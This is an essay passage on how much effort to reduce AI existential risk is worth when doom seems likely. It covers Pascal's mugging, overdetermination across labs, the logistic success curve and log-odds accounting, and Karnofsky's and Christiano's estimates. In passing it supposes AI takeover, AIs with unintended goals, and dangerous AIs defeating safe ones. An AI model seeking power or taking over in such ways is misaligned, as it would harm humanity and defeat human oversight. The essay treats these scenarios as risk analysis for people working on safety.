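| | Waterfall | Tightrope | Bumper | Doom on the present course | Survival if everyone does their best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
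| Carla | 90% | 5% | 5% | 95% | 10% |
| Dev | 5% | 90% | 5% | 95% | 95% |

Carla is close to the fatalist claim and Dev is nowhere near it, though a survey of p(doom) would list them side by side.

Dev's 95% applies to the present course, so his overall estimate must also allow for a change of course. To keep that estimate at 90% or more, he would have to put the chance of such a change below about 6%. Anyone who thinks doom is nearly certain overall must think that anything people might do to save humanity either wouldn't work or is very unlikely to be done. There is no point in trying something that wouldn't work. But if something would work, a forecast that people won't do it isn't a reason for them not to do it, just as a smoker's certainty that he will never quit isn't a reason to keep smoking.

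### Thornley's stranger and God's coin

Disputes about dependence often turn into disputes about whether AI safety work is a "Pascal's mugging". In this puzzle, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance he is telling the truth seems to justify handing it over. Most people think you should keep the wallet. Some critics say that asking people to devote their careers to AI safety is the same kind of request. Defenders often reply that it can't be a mugging, because the probability of doom is high.

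In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that both sides are wrong. He imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time, sending everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think there is one chance in a "bajillion" that he is telling the truth. The stranger reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people, and adds that this can't be a Pascal's mugging because the chance of hell is 50%.

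The 50% chance of hell is not in itself a reason to pay. The reason to pay is the chance that your payment sends everyone to heaven when they would otherwise have gone to hell, which is half of one in a bajillion. With 10 bajillion people, paying still saves five people from hell on average, which is why the offer is a puzzle. But the offer would be hardly any better if the stranger quoted a 99% chance of hell.

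So anyone who thinks they can help avert doom needs a separate argument for that. Thornley briefly argues that your chance of personally averting doom is high, "or at least high enough", because the situation is still unsettled and you are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies.

A short chain of acquaintances doesn't guarantee much influence, though. If each of four people has a 10% chance of persuading the next, the message gets through one time in 10,000. If each has a 1% chance, it gets through one time in 100 million. Both odds are far better than one in a bajillion, but the person at the end still has to change the outcome. Someone who considers doom nearly certain would also have to explain which parts of the situation are still undecided.

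A forum post called *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* tries to calculate what one career achieves. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. In the simplest version, 350 people work in the field, expanding it to 10,000 would cut the risk by 10 percentage points, and every newcomer helps equally. One more career then averts about 10 microdooms. Another version assumes that 100,000 people would cut the risk by 20 points, with each newcomer helping less than the one before:

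0.2 × ln(351/350) ÷ ln(100,000) ≈ 0.00005, or about 50 in a million.

With 3,500 people already in the field, the same formula gives about 5 in a million. The result also depends on how much the whole field can reduce the risk, which the post simply assumes. In a waterfall world, the result would be zero however many people joined. One commenter thought the calculation overstated the value of research, because most papers have little influence and other people would eventually have written some of the useful ones.

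It isn't clear whether a 50 in a million chance is too small to act on. In another discussion, someone who accepted roughly that figure said devoting a career to it still seemed Pascalian. Another participant replied that this was a 1 in 20,000 chance, and that people vote, fight in wars and campaign for difficult policies at long odds. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* makes a similar case, pointing out that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks or try to prevent them. Wearing a seatbelt or buying insurance takes much less commitment than a career, however, so these habits don't show how small a chance is worth a whole working life.

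Several people who replied to Thornley asked whose actions he meant. One said that people who cite a high probability of doom are usually arguing about what society or the US government should do, and assume that governments could greatly reduce the risk. Thornley agreed that this assumption was safe enough to leave unstated. But he had mostly seen the argument made to individuals worried about their own careers, and he thought the corresponding assumption about individuals was much too doubtful to leave unstated. Someone who expects superintelligence to be cheap enough for anyone to build might reject the assumption even for governments.

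Another commenter changed the story so that a very large number of people could each hand over a wallet, and all the wallets together would certainly save everyone. Each contribution would still have only a tiny effect. But if everyone refused, everyone would go to hell, so refusing can't be a good rule for the group. The same reasoning applies to AI safety if thousands of people can together reduce the risk substantially.

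Another reply was that work with a small chance of averting doom also has a small chance of causing it. Many people in the field think that some respected projects make matters worse, but they disagree about which ones. Thornley agreed that people should weigh both chances before starting a project.

### One laboratory or all of them

An outcome is overdetermined when it has several independent causes, each sufficient to produce it, so that removing any one would not prevent it. If all five members of a firing squad aim well, the prisoner dies even if one refuses to shoot. Each can truthfully say his shot made no difference, yet the prisoner would live if all five refused.

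Yudkowsky described AI in much this way in his 2022 "death with dignity" post. He wrote that even if DeepMind and Anthropic understood the danger and both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world "a year(?) later". That June, in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster, he estimated that five other developers would be able to destroy the world two years after the leading developer could. If all the powerful developers held back together, he argued, they would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

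Yudkowsky thought that no laboratory could prevent doom by stopping, but he named a condition that would lift the deadline, and a halt agreement would be meant to meet it. He also didn't think alignment was impossible. He wrote in the same list that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

Postponing disaster by a year would also be worth something, because billions of people would live a year longer and governments would have more time to act. Garfinkel counts buying time among the ways to lower the total risk, but a wasted year wouldn't make eventual survival any more likely.

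An outcome can be nearly certain whatever any one laboratory does but still depend on what all of them do. Suppose five laboratories each have an independent 80% chance of building a lethal system. Humanity survives only if none of them does, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or 0.032%.

If one project quits, the chance of survival rises to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. That is five times better, but doom is still more than 99.8% likely. If instead all five projects continue under an agreement that cuts each one's chance of building a lethal system from 80% to 10%, the chance of survival is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

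Without an agreement, the effect of quitting depends on how many others have already quit:

| Projects still running | Chance of survival | Gain from the latest withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.032% | |
| 4 | 0.16% | 0.13 points |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.64 points |
| 2 | 4% | 3.2 points |
| 1 | 20% | 16 points |
| 0 | 100% | 80 points |

The first project to quit adds about an eighth of a percentage point, and the last adds 80 points. To know what its withdrawal would achieve, a project therefore has to consider how the others might respond. Even a 1% chance that quitting would bring about the agreement would add roughly 0.6 points, several times more than the direct effect.

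Real projects aren't independent, because they use similar methods and face the same technical problem. At the opposite extreme, suppose there is an 80% chance that alignment is so hard that every project would build a lethal system, and a 20% chance that none would. Each project is as dangerous as before, but the chance of survival is now 20%, and it would stay at 20% if four of the five projects quit. Shared causes make survival more likely than in the independent case, but they also make it less useful for one laboratory to withdraw, although stopping all five would still prevent doom.

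Quitting might even lower the chance of survival. If the staff and investors of the project that quit moved to the other four and raised each one's chance of building a lethal system from 80% to 87%, the chance of survival would fall to 0.029%, slightly below where it started.

The belief that doom is inevitable can also affect the outcome. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) study a related debate about whether AI will transform society, for good or ill. They distinguish people who think this is inevitable from people who think it is only likely. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge thought it inevitable, partly because he believed people would do anything to create superintelligence first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers it likely, but only if present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible.

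Fisher and Severini point out that belief in the transformation creates pressure to reach it first. Similarly, a director of one of the five projects who is sure that the other four will continue has little reason to stop, and if all five directors think this way, none will stop. Each would be right that quitting alone achieves very little, but the five could still prevent the disaster by stopping together.

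Getting all five to stop could still be extremely difficult. *AI Survival Stories* argues that a ban lasting thousands of years would have to be an equilibrium, an arrangement that nobody gains by abandoning. That is a strong reason to doubt that a ban will happen or last, but it doesn't affect how much a ban would help while it held.

### Was doom settled years ago?

Some people think that it was too late well before today's AI companies existed. In the discussion below *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, one commenter asked whether anything would have changed if OpenAI had never started, apart from a delay of a few years. The commenter thought not, because doom already seemed overdetermined in 2010, for several reasons:

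- Humans are barely clever enough to have industrialised, and most of them will never follow the arguments about AI.
- Institutions learn best from disasters they live through, which nobody can do with extinction. They didn't do nearly enough to prevent another pandemic even after Covid-19.
- Markets are good at directing effort toward growth, and no comparable system directs it toward preventing extinction.
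- Economic freedom, democracy and technological progress usually serve people well, but they become dangerous once a research project can kill everyone. Voters have never experienced extinction, so politicians have little reason to make it their top priority.

Another participant took "overdetermined" to mean that each of these reasons would guarantee doom on its own, and thought this was far from obvious. The first commenter replied that they had instead meant that by 2010 the world was already heading for a situation in which doom was more than 99% likely, whichever companies existed.

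Most of the list supports a high probability of doom without showing that the outcome was fixed. It might explain why replacing one company with another wouldn't help, or why governments probably won't act. To show that nothing could help, the commenter would need to argue that even determined government action would fail.

The commenter described a policy that might work: a worldwide ban on AI research and a freeze on computing power, enforced by credible threats of nuclear war. The only objection to how the policy would work once governments adopted it was that AI research and chip production are harder to detect than nuclear weapons. That objection needs much more support. *AI Survival Stories* notes that the specialised chips used to train large models are scarce and very hard to make, and considers some proposals for monitoring them promising.

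The commenter also mentioned dath ilan, a world in one of Yudkowsky's stories. Its people are far more intelligent than we are, and their world government conspires to slow down computing while researchers work on alignment. Our world can't realistically become like that in the next few years. Still, if such a world would survive, doom depends on human choices and institutions, however unlikely those are to change in time.

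Ruby thought another 50 years might have made a difference, because people would have had longer to work on alignment and perhaps even to replace the US political system, which a small group of capable people had created. The commenter replied that researchers get much better feedback on making AI more capable than on aligning it, so the extra decades would have left the world in the same position. This is a better argument that the outcome was settled than the list of reasons, because it covers what would happen if the circumstances were different. But it depends on alignment research staying as hard to check as it was in 2025, and on nobody using the time to reform institutions.

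The commenter claimed that superintelligence could never have been 50 years away, but admitted to speaking with hindsight. Ruby pointed out that before the recent successes of deep learning, nobody could assume that more computing power would keep producing better AI. The French philosopher Henri Bergson coined the term "retrospective determinism" for the mistake of thinking that something was bound to happen because it did. Now that AI has progressed rapidly, it's easy to forget how uncertain that progress looked. The case that doom was inevitable is even weaker, because doom hasn't happened.

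*Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction* prompted a similar debate. The essay argues that competition will drive humanity to build an AI that destroys it. One reader thought society should have pursued wisdom before intelligence. The author asked whether that had ever been possible, or whether competition had doomed any such attempt from the start. The reader replied that it was very hard to say, because nobody had tried.

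Another reader noted that the author had written much of the essay with an AI model and found the model's agreement chilling. The reader compared this to setting up a chessboard so that one side will lose in five moves. The loss has more to do with the starting position than with chess in general. Similarly, an argument that assumes no competitor will ever hold back will unsurprisingly conclude that nobody does.

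Yudkowsky was more careful on this point, even in a post that called survival "unattainable". He considered MIRI's work on alignment a failure, but said it had been right to try. Before anyone had made a serious attempt, he wrote, it "wasn't subjectively overdetermined" that the problem would be too hard. In other words, the problem may have been too hard all along, but nobody could have known that without working on it.

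Ruby drew a similar distinction using a coin that has landed but that nobody has seen. People should still give heads a 50% chance, even though the result is fixed. The comparison suits facts that people can only discover, such as how difficult alignment is. It doesn't suit the future as a whole, because working on a problem may be what solves it.

Even if determinism is true, the outcome may still depend on what people decide. If the universe runs like a computer program with only one possible result, people's decisions are part of that program. A chess computer's next move may be fully determined, but the computer still has to calculate it, and whether it wins depends on that calculation.

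### Certain failure can still be better or worse

Even if failure were certain, people could still affect how much damage it did. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine watching a rock climber who you are sure will fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would let her climb higher but wouldn't stop her from eventually falling. You shouldn't give it to her, because although she will fall either way, she will break a few bones if she falls now and may die if she falls from higher up.

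The three philosophers use this story to argue that AI safety measures could be dangerous. If a serious AI failure is certain, failures get worse as AI becomes more powerful, and safety measures postpone the first failure, then those measures may lead to a worse disaster. They count any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths as a failure. That threshold is far below human extinction, so someone could be certain of failure in this sense and still think doom unlikely.

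The argument has less force once an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone. As Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge in a note, climbing higher doesn't make a fall worse for a climber who is already high enough to die from it, although an AI might be able to do things worse than killing people. Yudkowsky expects the first failure of a superintelligence to kill everyone, so on his view the argument matters mainly for weaker systems, whose failures people could survive and learn from.

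Another option is to limit the damage from an AI failure that nobody can prevent, like putting a net under the climber. The philosophers expect this to be difficult too.

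## How much does effort help when success is very unlikely?

Work that makes humanity's odds of survival several times better can hardly change the probability if survival is very unlikely to begin with. If the chance of survival is one in a million, making the odds five times better raises it to five in a million. If the chance is 15%, the same improvement raises it to 47%. Two people who agree on how much the work improves the odds can therefore disagree about whether it was worth doing, because they started from different estimates of the chance of survival.

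### The logistic success curve

A 20% chance of survival means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. If p is the probability of survival and x is the log odds, then

x = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

Solving this for p gives the logistic success curve:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)).

When x is 0, the odds are even and p is 50%. As x falls, p gets closer and closer to 0% without reaching it, and as x rises, p approaches 100% in the same way. The graph is a stretched-out S, nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. Its slope at any point is

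dp/dx = p(1 − p),

which is 0.25 at a 50% chance of survival and about 0.001 at a 0.1% chance. So a small improvement in log odds adds about 250 times as much to the probability of survival in the middle of the curve as it does at 0.1%.

The logarithm turns multiplication into addition. Doubling the odds moves a person the same distance along the x-axis wherever they start, and people often call that distance one bit. The probability after doubling the odds is 2p ÷ (1 + p), which gives these results:

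| Chance of survival before | After doubling the odds | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 points |
| 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 points |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 points |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 points |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 points |
| 99.9% | 99.95% | 0.05 points |

The biggest possible gain from one doubling is about 17 points, for someone who starts at 41% and ends at 59%.

Effort makes little difference when survival is almost certain, much as when doom is almost certain. For someone who is 99% sure that humanity will survive AI, halving the remaining risk raises the chance of survival by only half a percentage point. Someone who thinks AI is almost certainly harmless and someone who thinks it is almost certainly lethal could both decide, for opposite reasons, that a career in AI safety would hardly change anything.

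A forum post called *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that how far people can change the probability of doom matters more than its exact value. It compares cutting the probability from 10% to 1% with cutting it from 99% to 90%. Each cut adds 9 points to the chance of survival and makes the odds of survival 11 times better. Only the cut from 99% to 90% makes the expected value of the future ten times greater, because it raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%, though the post claims this for both. The other cut raises the chance of survival from 90% to 99%, an increase of a tenth.

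The comparison leaves out probabilities near 50%. Starting from 50%, an elevenfold improvement in the odds would add 42 percentage points instead of 9. So it matters whether the probability of doom is 50% or 99%, unless one already knows how many points a project will gain. Someone who sets priorities for a living replied to the post that widely credible estimates would be worth more than billions of dollars spent on reducing risk, partly because governments and companies need such estimates to decide how much risk to accept.

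The formula converts log odds into a probability, and it applies to anything that might succeed or fail, not just AI. We can't use it to answer the empirical questions of whether a year of research really doubles the odds of survival, and whether it would do so equally when survival is likely and when it is unlikely.

### The drone company that nobody could save

Yudkowsky used the curve in 2017 to explain when to give up. MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* is a fictional conversation between Amber, who has invested in a start-up, and Coral, a computer security expert. The start-up has raised $100 million to build drones that will buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. The dialogue is ostensibly about software, but readers also took it to be about AI.

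The company plans to start thinking about security once it has a working prototype and a small market. Amber has warned its head, Mr. Topaz, that somebody might trick the drones into giving away money. He replied that of course nobody would program them to hand out money to just anyone.

Coral thinks this reply shows that Topaz has almost no chance of overseeing secure software. People who build secure systems habitually imagine how a system might fail, while Topaz imagines only how it will work. He fears competitors rather than his own product, so he won't accept anything that slows him down. An adviser whom the investors forced on him would have too little authority to change that.

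Amber begs Coral not to give up, since raising the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would do a great deal of good. Coral answers that people sometimes have to "triage our efforts and give up on what can't be salvaged". She puts the odds against success at 1,000,000:1. If she and Amber are very polite and manage to teach Topaz a few things, they might improve his odds fivefold, to 200,000:1 against. Rounded to a tenth of a percent, his chance of success is 0.0% either way. If the project had started with a 15% chance, she says, it would make sense to try to raise it to 30% or 80%.

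Amber was thinking in percentage points, so asking for a 10% chance seemed modest to her. Reaching 10% from Coral's starting point would require multiplying the odds of success by about 110,000, which is more than seven fivefold improvements in a row would achieve.

When success is very unlikely, harm is as hard to see as improvement. Coral warns that if a rival company made Topaz rush, his chance of success might become ten times worse, but it would round to 0.0% both before and after. Her real objection to a badly led rival is that it would make things harder for anybody trying to bring a secure drone to market first.

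A doctor doing triage leaves a hopeless patient to treat another who might live. Coral can suggest leaving Topaz because there could be another drone company with much better leadership and far more money, although she has no idea how Amber would bring one about. There is no replacement for humanity, so her advice is a good reason to abandon a laboratory or research programme that can't succeed, but no obvious reason to stop trying to survive.

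Even Coral eventually agrees to talk to Topaz, explaining that, as a character in a dialogue, she has little better to do with her time. For a real person, whether a one-in-a-million improvement is worth an afternoon depends on what else they could do with the time.

### Why count in log odds?

By 2022, Yudkowsky thought that humanity was in roughly Topaz's position. His "death with dignity" post proposed measuring people's contributions by how much they improve humanity's log odds of survival, partly to give people who expect to fail a reason to keep trying. A project that doubles the chance of survival would count as one bit of progress, even if the chance rounds to 0% both before and after. Yudkowsky had used the same arithmetic to explain why the drone company was doomed, but here he used it to give credit for small improvements.

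Paul Christiano replied that he disagreed with most of the post's factual claims and disliked most of its wording, but he liked the measure. He thought people with very different expectations could more easily agree that a piece of work reduces doom by one bit than that it cuts doom in half.

Christiano gave an example in which Yudkowsky puts the risk of doom at 99% and he puts it at 20%. Suppose researchers find a practical way to make sense of what an AI knows about the world, and the method also suggests how to attack other problems. Christiano might halve his estimate, from 20% to 10%, while Yudkowsky might lower his by only about 1%, from 99% to 98%. Christiano would seem far more impressed by the result.

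In terms of odds, though, the two reactions are almost the same. Yudkowsky's odds of survival go from 1:99 to 1:49, slightly more than double, and Christiano's go from 4:1 to 9:1, a factor of 2.25. The discovery shifts each estimate by about one bit, which is a doubling of the odds. Christiano concluded that there are two separate questions, how much the work helps to solve the problem and how likely humanity is to be doomed anyway, and that the disagreement is mostly about the second.

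Another commenter explained the idea with a combination lock. Two people are trying to open it in the dark and can't tell how many dials it has. Learning that the first digit is 3 makes their next guess ten times more likely to be right, which is 3.32 bits of progress. If one person thinks there are three dials and the other thinks there are ten, they will put the chance of guessing the rest at 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion, but they can still agree on how much they have learned. The commenter suggested that optimists and pessimists might likewise both regard training AI with human feedback as useful progress, even if the pessimists expect the remaining problems to kill everyone.

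In the lock example, everyone agrees that the 3 belongs to the combination, but in alignment people often disagree about whether a piece of work is progress. Yudkowsky's post dismissed Christiano's research plans as having no chance of working in time, which sounds like a disagreement about how much the plans help as well as how much help humanity needs. Log odds can separate these two disagreements, but people may still disagree about progress.

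### Research that has to clear a bar

The same discussion produced a simple model in which equal amounts of progress do lead to equal gains in log odds. Suppose researchers solve alignment only if the quality of their work is above some bar. They can't be sure how good the work will turn out to be, because some of that depends on luck. If m is its average quality, T is the height of the bar and s measures how much luck can move the result, then

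P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(m − T) ÷ s)).

The log odds of success are therefore (m − T) ÷ s, and raising the average quality m by one unit adds 1/s to them, however high the bar T is. An optimist who thinks the bar is low and a pessimist who thinks it is very high can both credit a researcher with the same improvement in log odds. The calculation also works if the research quality is known and T is uncertain, as long as the uncertainty has the same shape.

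People who place the bar at different heights will expect the same improvement in quality to raise the chance of success by different amounts. If s is 1, one more unit of quality raises that chance from 0.09% to 0.25% when the bar is seven units above the average, and from 50% to 73% when the bar is at the average.

One of the model's assumptions is that luck follows a logistic distribution, which resembles a bell curve but makes extreme results more common. With an ordinary bell curve, the gain in log odds would depend on how far away the bar is. Raising the average by one standard deviation multiplies the odds by about 17 if the bar is three standard deviations away, but by only about five if it is one away. The work would therefore raise a pessimist's log odds more than a moderate's, although it would still add only 2 percentage points to the pessimist's chance of success and 34 to the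 moderate's.

The model also assumes that no bar is out of reach. If present methods can't produce an aligned superintelligence even with the best of luck, making them slightly better doesn't help, and the log odds of success stay at minus infinity until somebody finds another approach. The model further assumes that the bar stays still. Some alignment research makes AI systems more useful, and if that helps companies build more powerful systems sooner, the bar might rise as quickly as the quality of the research.

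Good research isn't the only requirement for survival. Soares also wanted an organisation capable of using the research safely and a strategy for preventing disaster elsewhere. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that both of those are in place, whatever researchers do. Then even perfect alignment research can't raise the chance of survival above 1%. Doubling the odds of solving alignment from 1:1 to 2:1 would raise the overall chance from 0.5% to 0.67%. Someone who believes this should probably look for work on the other two conditions instead of tracking how much research has improved the odds of solving alignment.

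### What matters is the probability

The main objection to counting in log odds is that equal gains in log odds can save very different numbers of lives. For example, two hospital wards might have a thousand patients each, with every patient having a 50% chance of recovery on the first ward and a 0.1% chance on the second. A treatment that doubles the odds of recovery would give each patient exactly one bit, but it would save about 167 more people on the first ward and one more on the second. If only a thousand doses were left, hardly anyone would think the two wards had an equal claim to them.

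A person with a single estimate of the danger will usually make the same choice under either measure. If project A is sure to give humanity a 2% chance of survival and project B a 3% chance, B is better on both. The measures can conflict when an action's effect on that chance is uncertain.

One commenter on the 2022 post compared a plan that gives humanity a 0.5% chance of survival with a gamble that is equally likely to give it a 0.1% or a 1% chance. The gamble is better, because its overall chance of survival is 0.55%. But someone who averages the log odds will treat the gamble as a chance of about 0.32% and choose the worse plan.

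The same mistake could make people avoid information. Suppose the chance of survival is either 0.1% or 1%, with equal probability, and a sealed report says which. Reading it doesn't make anyone less safe, and it might help people plan. But on average, reading it would lower their estimated log odds of survival, so someone whose goal was to raise those log odds would have a reason to leave it sealed.

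A reply in the same thread defended log odds as a rule of thumb for people who expect many more chances to improve the situation. It compared these people to a gambler offered a bet with a 51% chance of doubling all her money and a 49% chance of losing it. The bet looks favourable if she makes it only once, but after ten such bets in a row she has about a 0.1% chance of having any money left. She does better by betting a fraction of her money each time and letting her winnings build up. On this view, people should aim for probability in the long run but collect improvements in log odds while they are at the bottom of the curve.

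Improvements that look worthless alone can matter a lot together. Doubling the odds of survival ten times raises the chance from 0.1% to about 51%. The first five doublings raise it only to about 3%, but they matter as much as the last five, because skipping any one of the ten would leave the final chance at about 34%.

Another person in the thread pointed out that people who expect nine more doublings can't also believe that humanity has a 0.1% chance, since an honest estimate already includes the improvements they expect. The 0.1% could be the chance of survival if everyone stopped work today, in which case the real chance may be much higher. Or it could be an overall estimate, in which case the later doublings probably won't happen and the first one is worth about as little as it looks. The defence of log odds works best with the first meaning, but many people who quote such numbers don't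 say which they mean.

Log odds can also make a plan look better than it is, because a person with very little chance of success has nothing to compare it with. One commenter pictured the survivors of a plane crash swimming west toward a shore at an unknown distance. Optimists and pessimists could agree on how far they had swum. Supposedly they could also agree to swim as far as possible, but anyone who thinks the shore is a thousand miles away has a good reason to stay near the wreckage and hope for a boat.

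### Not knowing where we are on the curve

Coral's odds of 1,000,000:1 are hard to take literally. In the comments on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, one reader asked whether she could make a million such predictions and be wrong only once. The reader thought a good security expert would worry more about being mistaken, and mentioned PayPal. Its founders didn't know at first that fraud would be a problem, yet the company succeeded largely because it was good at fighting it. If there were a 1% chance that Coral had misjudged Topaz, and his chance of success in that case were 15%, his overall chance would be about 1 in 670.

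This sort of doubt has a large effect on how much work is worth. Take Emil, who is 90% sure that humanity has a 0.1% chance of survival. He gives the other 10% to the possibility that the pessimists have made a mistake somewhere, and that the chance is really 50%. His overall probability of survival is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5.1%,

so he still puts doom at about 95% and holds a near-certain doom view.

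Now suppose Emil can do something that would double the odds of survival in either case. If the bleak view is right, he gains about 0.1 points. If the hopeful view is right, he gains 16.7. Weighting each gain by how likely he thinks it is gives

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 16.7 ≈ 1.8 points.

About 95% of that gain comes from the hopeful view, which he considers unlikely. If he had ignored that view, he would have expected a gain of 0.1 points and underestimated the effect of his work about eighteenfold.

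He could also overestimate the gain. If he treated his overall 5.1% as a single position on the curve, he would expect doubling the odds to raise it to 9.7%, a gain of 4.6 points, which is more than twice the right answer. His 5.1% is an average of two very different situations, and doubling the odds would not have that effect in either of them.

The hopeful view would account for more than 60% of the expected gain even if Emil gave it only a 1% chance. The two views would contribute equally if he gave the hopeful one about a 0.6% chance. To give it a lower chance than that, he would have to be extraordinarily sure of an argument that rests on many disputed steps.

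Work that improves the odds by a tenth, but only if the hopeful view is right, would add 0.24 percentage points to Emil's overall chance of success. Work that doubles the odds, but only if the bleak view is right, would add 0.09. So Emil can believe the bleak view is probably true and still spend most of his time on work that would help only if the hopeful view is right. A commenter on the 2022 post pointed out that counting in log odds hides this, because doubling the odds counts the same on either view.

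In his dialogue, Yudkowsky warns against taking the idea too far. Amber, in despair, suggests assuming that everything Coral has said is false, because she can win only if it is. Coral replies that somebody might get away with this once in a lifetime, but that doing it repeatedly is madness. Each assumption is unlikely, and together they soon describe a world that almost certainly doesn't exist.

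Emil's calculation differs from Amber's suggestion because he keeps the 10% and doesn't tell himself that humanity has a 50% chance. He also has to consider what his work would do if the bleak view were right, which matters if the work could make things worse. If he joined an AI company to make it slightly safer, he would have to count any harm this did in the bleak worlds, which Amber's approach would let him ignore. The curve does mean, though, that harm in a nearly hopeless world lowers humanity's chances very little.

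Christiano thought that log odds helped with the same problem. He argued that pessimists often doom themselves at the start when they decide that any hope must come from one particular piece of luck. He preferred them to look for anything that would help across a broad range of pleasant surprises. That seems like good advice for Emil too, since he doesn't know what mistake, if any, the pessimists have made.

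### Karnofsky's case that we are not at the bottom

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that humanity's chance of success isn't close to zero. In "Success without dignity", a reply to Yudkowsky, he estimated that humanity would have more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the groups working to prevent AI catastrophe stopped growing and never made a surprising discovery.

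In his account, people first develop AI roughly as capable as humans. They might make it safe enough with fairly ordinary methods, such as using some AIs to look for flaws in others, trying to provoke bad behaviour before release, and rewarding an AI for each step of its work instead of only the final result. He thought aligning AI at this level might be easy or extremely difficult.

If it works, a very large number of reasonably safe AIs might then find a cheap way to align more powerful systems. They might produce such clear evidence of danger that governments agree to strict rules, or repair so many weaknesses in computer systems that a dangerous AI would have trouble finding one to exploit. Karnofsky thought any of these could be enough to keep dangerous AIs rare compared with safe ones.

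He considered three common reasons for thinking the plan hopeless. AI might pass human ability too quickly for anyone to use it in this way. Human-level AI might inevitably have dangerous ambitions. Or a few dangerous AIs might be able to defeat many safe ones, because attacking is easier than defending. He found all three plausible but gave each less than a 50% chance of being right.

Karnofsky's numbers are enough to support his modest conclusion. If each objection has a 49% chance of being right, any one of them would be fatal, and they are independent, there is still a 13% chance that none is right. If they tend to be right or wrong together, the chance is higher. To get near 0.1%, a pessimist would have to be very confident in at least one objection or add others. But Karnofsky offered little evidence for putting them below 50%. He said the burden of proof was on people who thought doom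 was nearly certain, and described his own picture as vague and possibly wishful.

Where people think humanity stands on the curve affects the kinds of work they respect. Karnofsky described a common attitude that only a miracle can save us, so the only work worth doing is buying time and supporting brilliant people with extraordinary ideas. He thought humanity was at a point on the curve where small gains matter, so ordinary improvements to security, safety standards and public communication could all help. He also suspected that the miracle view appeals to people who enjoy theory and dislike public relations. Even if that is true of some of them, they could still be right about the curve.

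Karnofsky, by then working at Anthropic, still held most of this view in July 2025, when he recorded the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. When asked about people who think small improvements are useless, he brought up the logistic success curve. He described it as a picture in which people keep doing good work and nothing happens until they pass a critical point and are suddenly safe.

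Karnofsky said he had tried hard to understand this view and failed. He thinks it assumes that an AI will ruthlessly maximise something, so people either get its goal exactly right or die. He instead expects AIs to want some things their makers didn't intend, but not to want power badly enough to take over the world. He pointed out that plenty of humans have bad values and still do useful work and follow the rules.

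This is a disagreement about how high the bar is in the threshold model. The bar may be far above anything present methods can reach if only a perfectly aligned AI is safe, but it is much lower if a partly aligned AI is safe enough to help with the next step. The curve still applies with a lower bar, but humanity is on a steeper part of it, where the improvements Karnofsky recommends would make a real difference.

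He had grown more hopeful about the technology since 2023, though he thought society was handling it worse than he had expected. He told 80,000 Hours that many people had once imagined AI going from the level of a fool to beyond Einstein's in hardly any time. Instead, researchers had by then spent about two and a half years with AIs clever enough to be worth studying but unable to take over. Companies had also got further than he expected by training AIs on short, well-defined tasks, which give an AI less reason to seek power than an instruction to make money by any means.

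Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky, summarised his position as a roughly 50% chance that things go well even if humanity stays reckless. A 50% chance would put humanity almost exactly where effort helps most. Karnofsky's own words were a little more hopeful. He guessed that there would "probably" be a happy ending even if people did a horrible job, and he rated humanity's actual performance as close to 0 out of 10.

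The good news Karnofsky cited might not last. He expected companies to give AIs longer tasks over time. He also saw about a 50% chance that once AIs could match human AI researchers, the field would make several years' worth of progress within six to twelve months, leaving much less time to study each new system. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, and a large part of his family's wealth depends on the company. When his interviewer asked whether so much money might distort people's judgement, he called the concern legitimate and said people should weigh his arguments instead of trusting him.

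Karnofsky's view can matter even to a pessimist who doesn't accept it. Emil gave a 10% chance that humanity's prospects are about even, which is close to giving Karnofsky a 10% chance of being right. That alone made Emil's work about eighteen times more valuable than the bleak view implied.

Christiano's estimates have meanwhile moved toward the middle of the curve from the more optimistic side. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% within one year and near 50% within three years, the latter if AI laboratories fail to take proactive steps. The 20% in his 2022 example had no deadline or condition, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But for someone whose estimate of the danger rose from 20% to 50%, the benefit of doubling the odds of safety would rise from 9 to 17 percentage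 points. The same improvement in the odds becomes more valuable as the estimated danger rises to about that level, then less valuable as it rises further.

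## Is it worth more to reduce a risk when the risk is higher?

An extra percentage point of survival probability is worth a great deal if a long, safe future would follow, and much less if another disaster would probably kill everyone soon afterward. Measuring risk reduction in log odds or percentage points doesn't account for this difference.

Most people assume that a bigger danger deserves more effort. Torres, who works on the ethics of human extinction, contrasts two estimates of the danger from AI. The philosopher Toby Ord gives about a 1 in 10 chance that unaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably permanent) in the next hundred years, while Yudkowsky puts the chance of annihilation above 95%. It seems obvious that Yudkowsky should place more value on reducing the risk than Ord.

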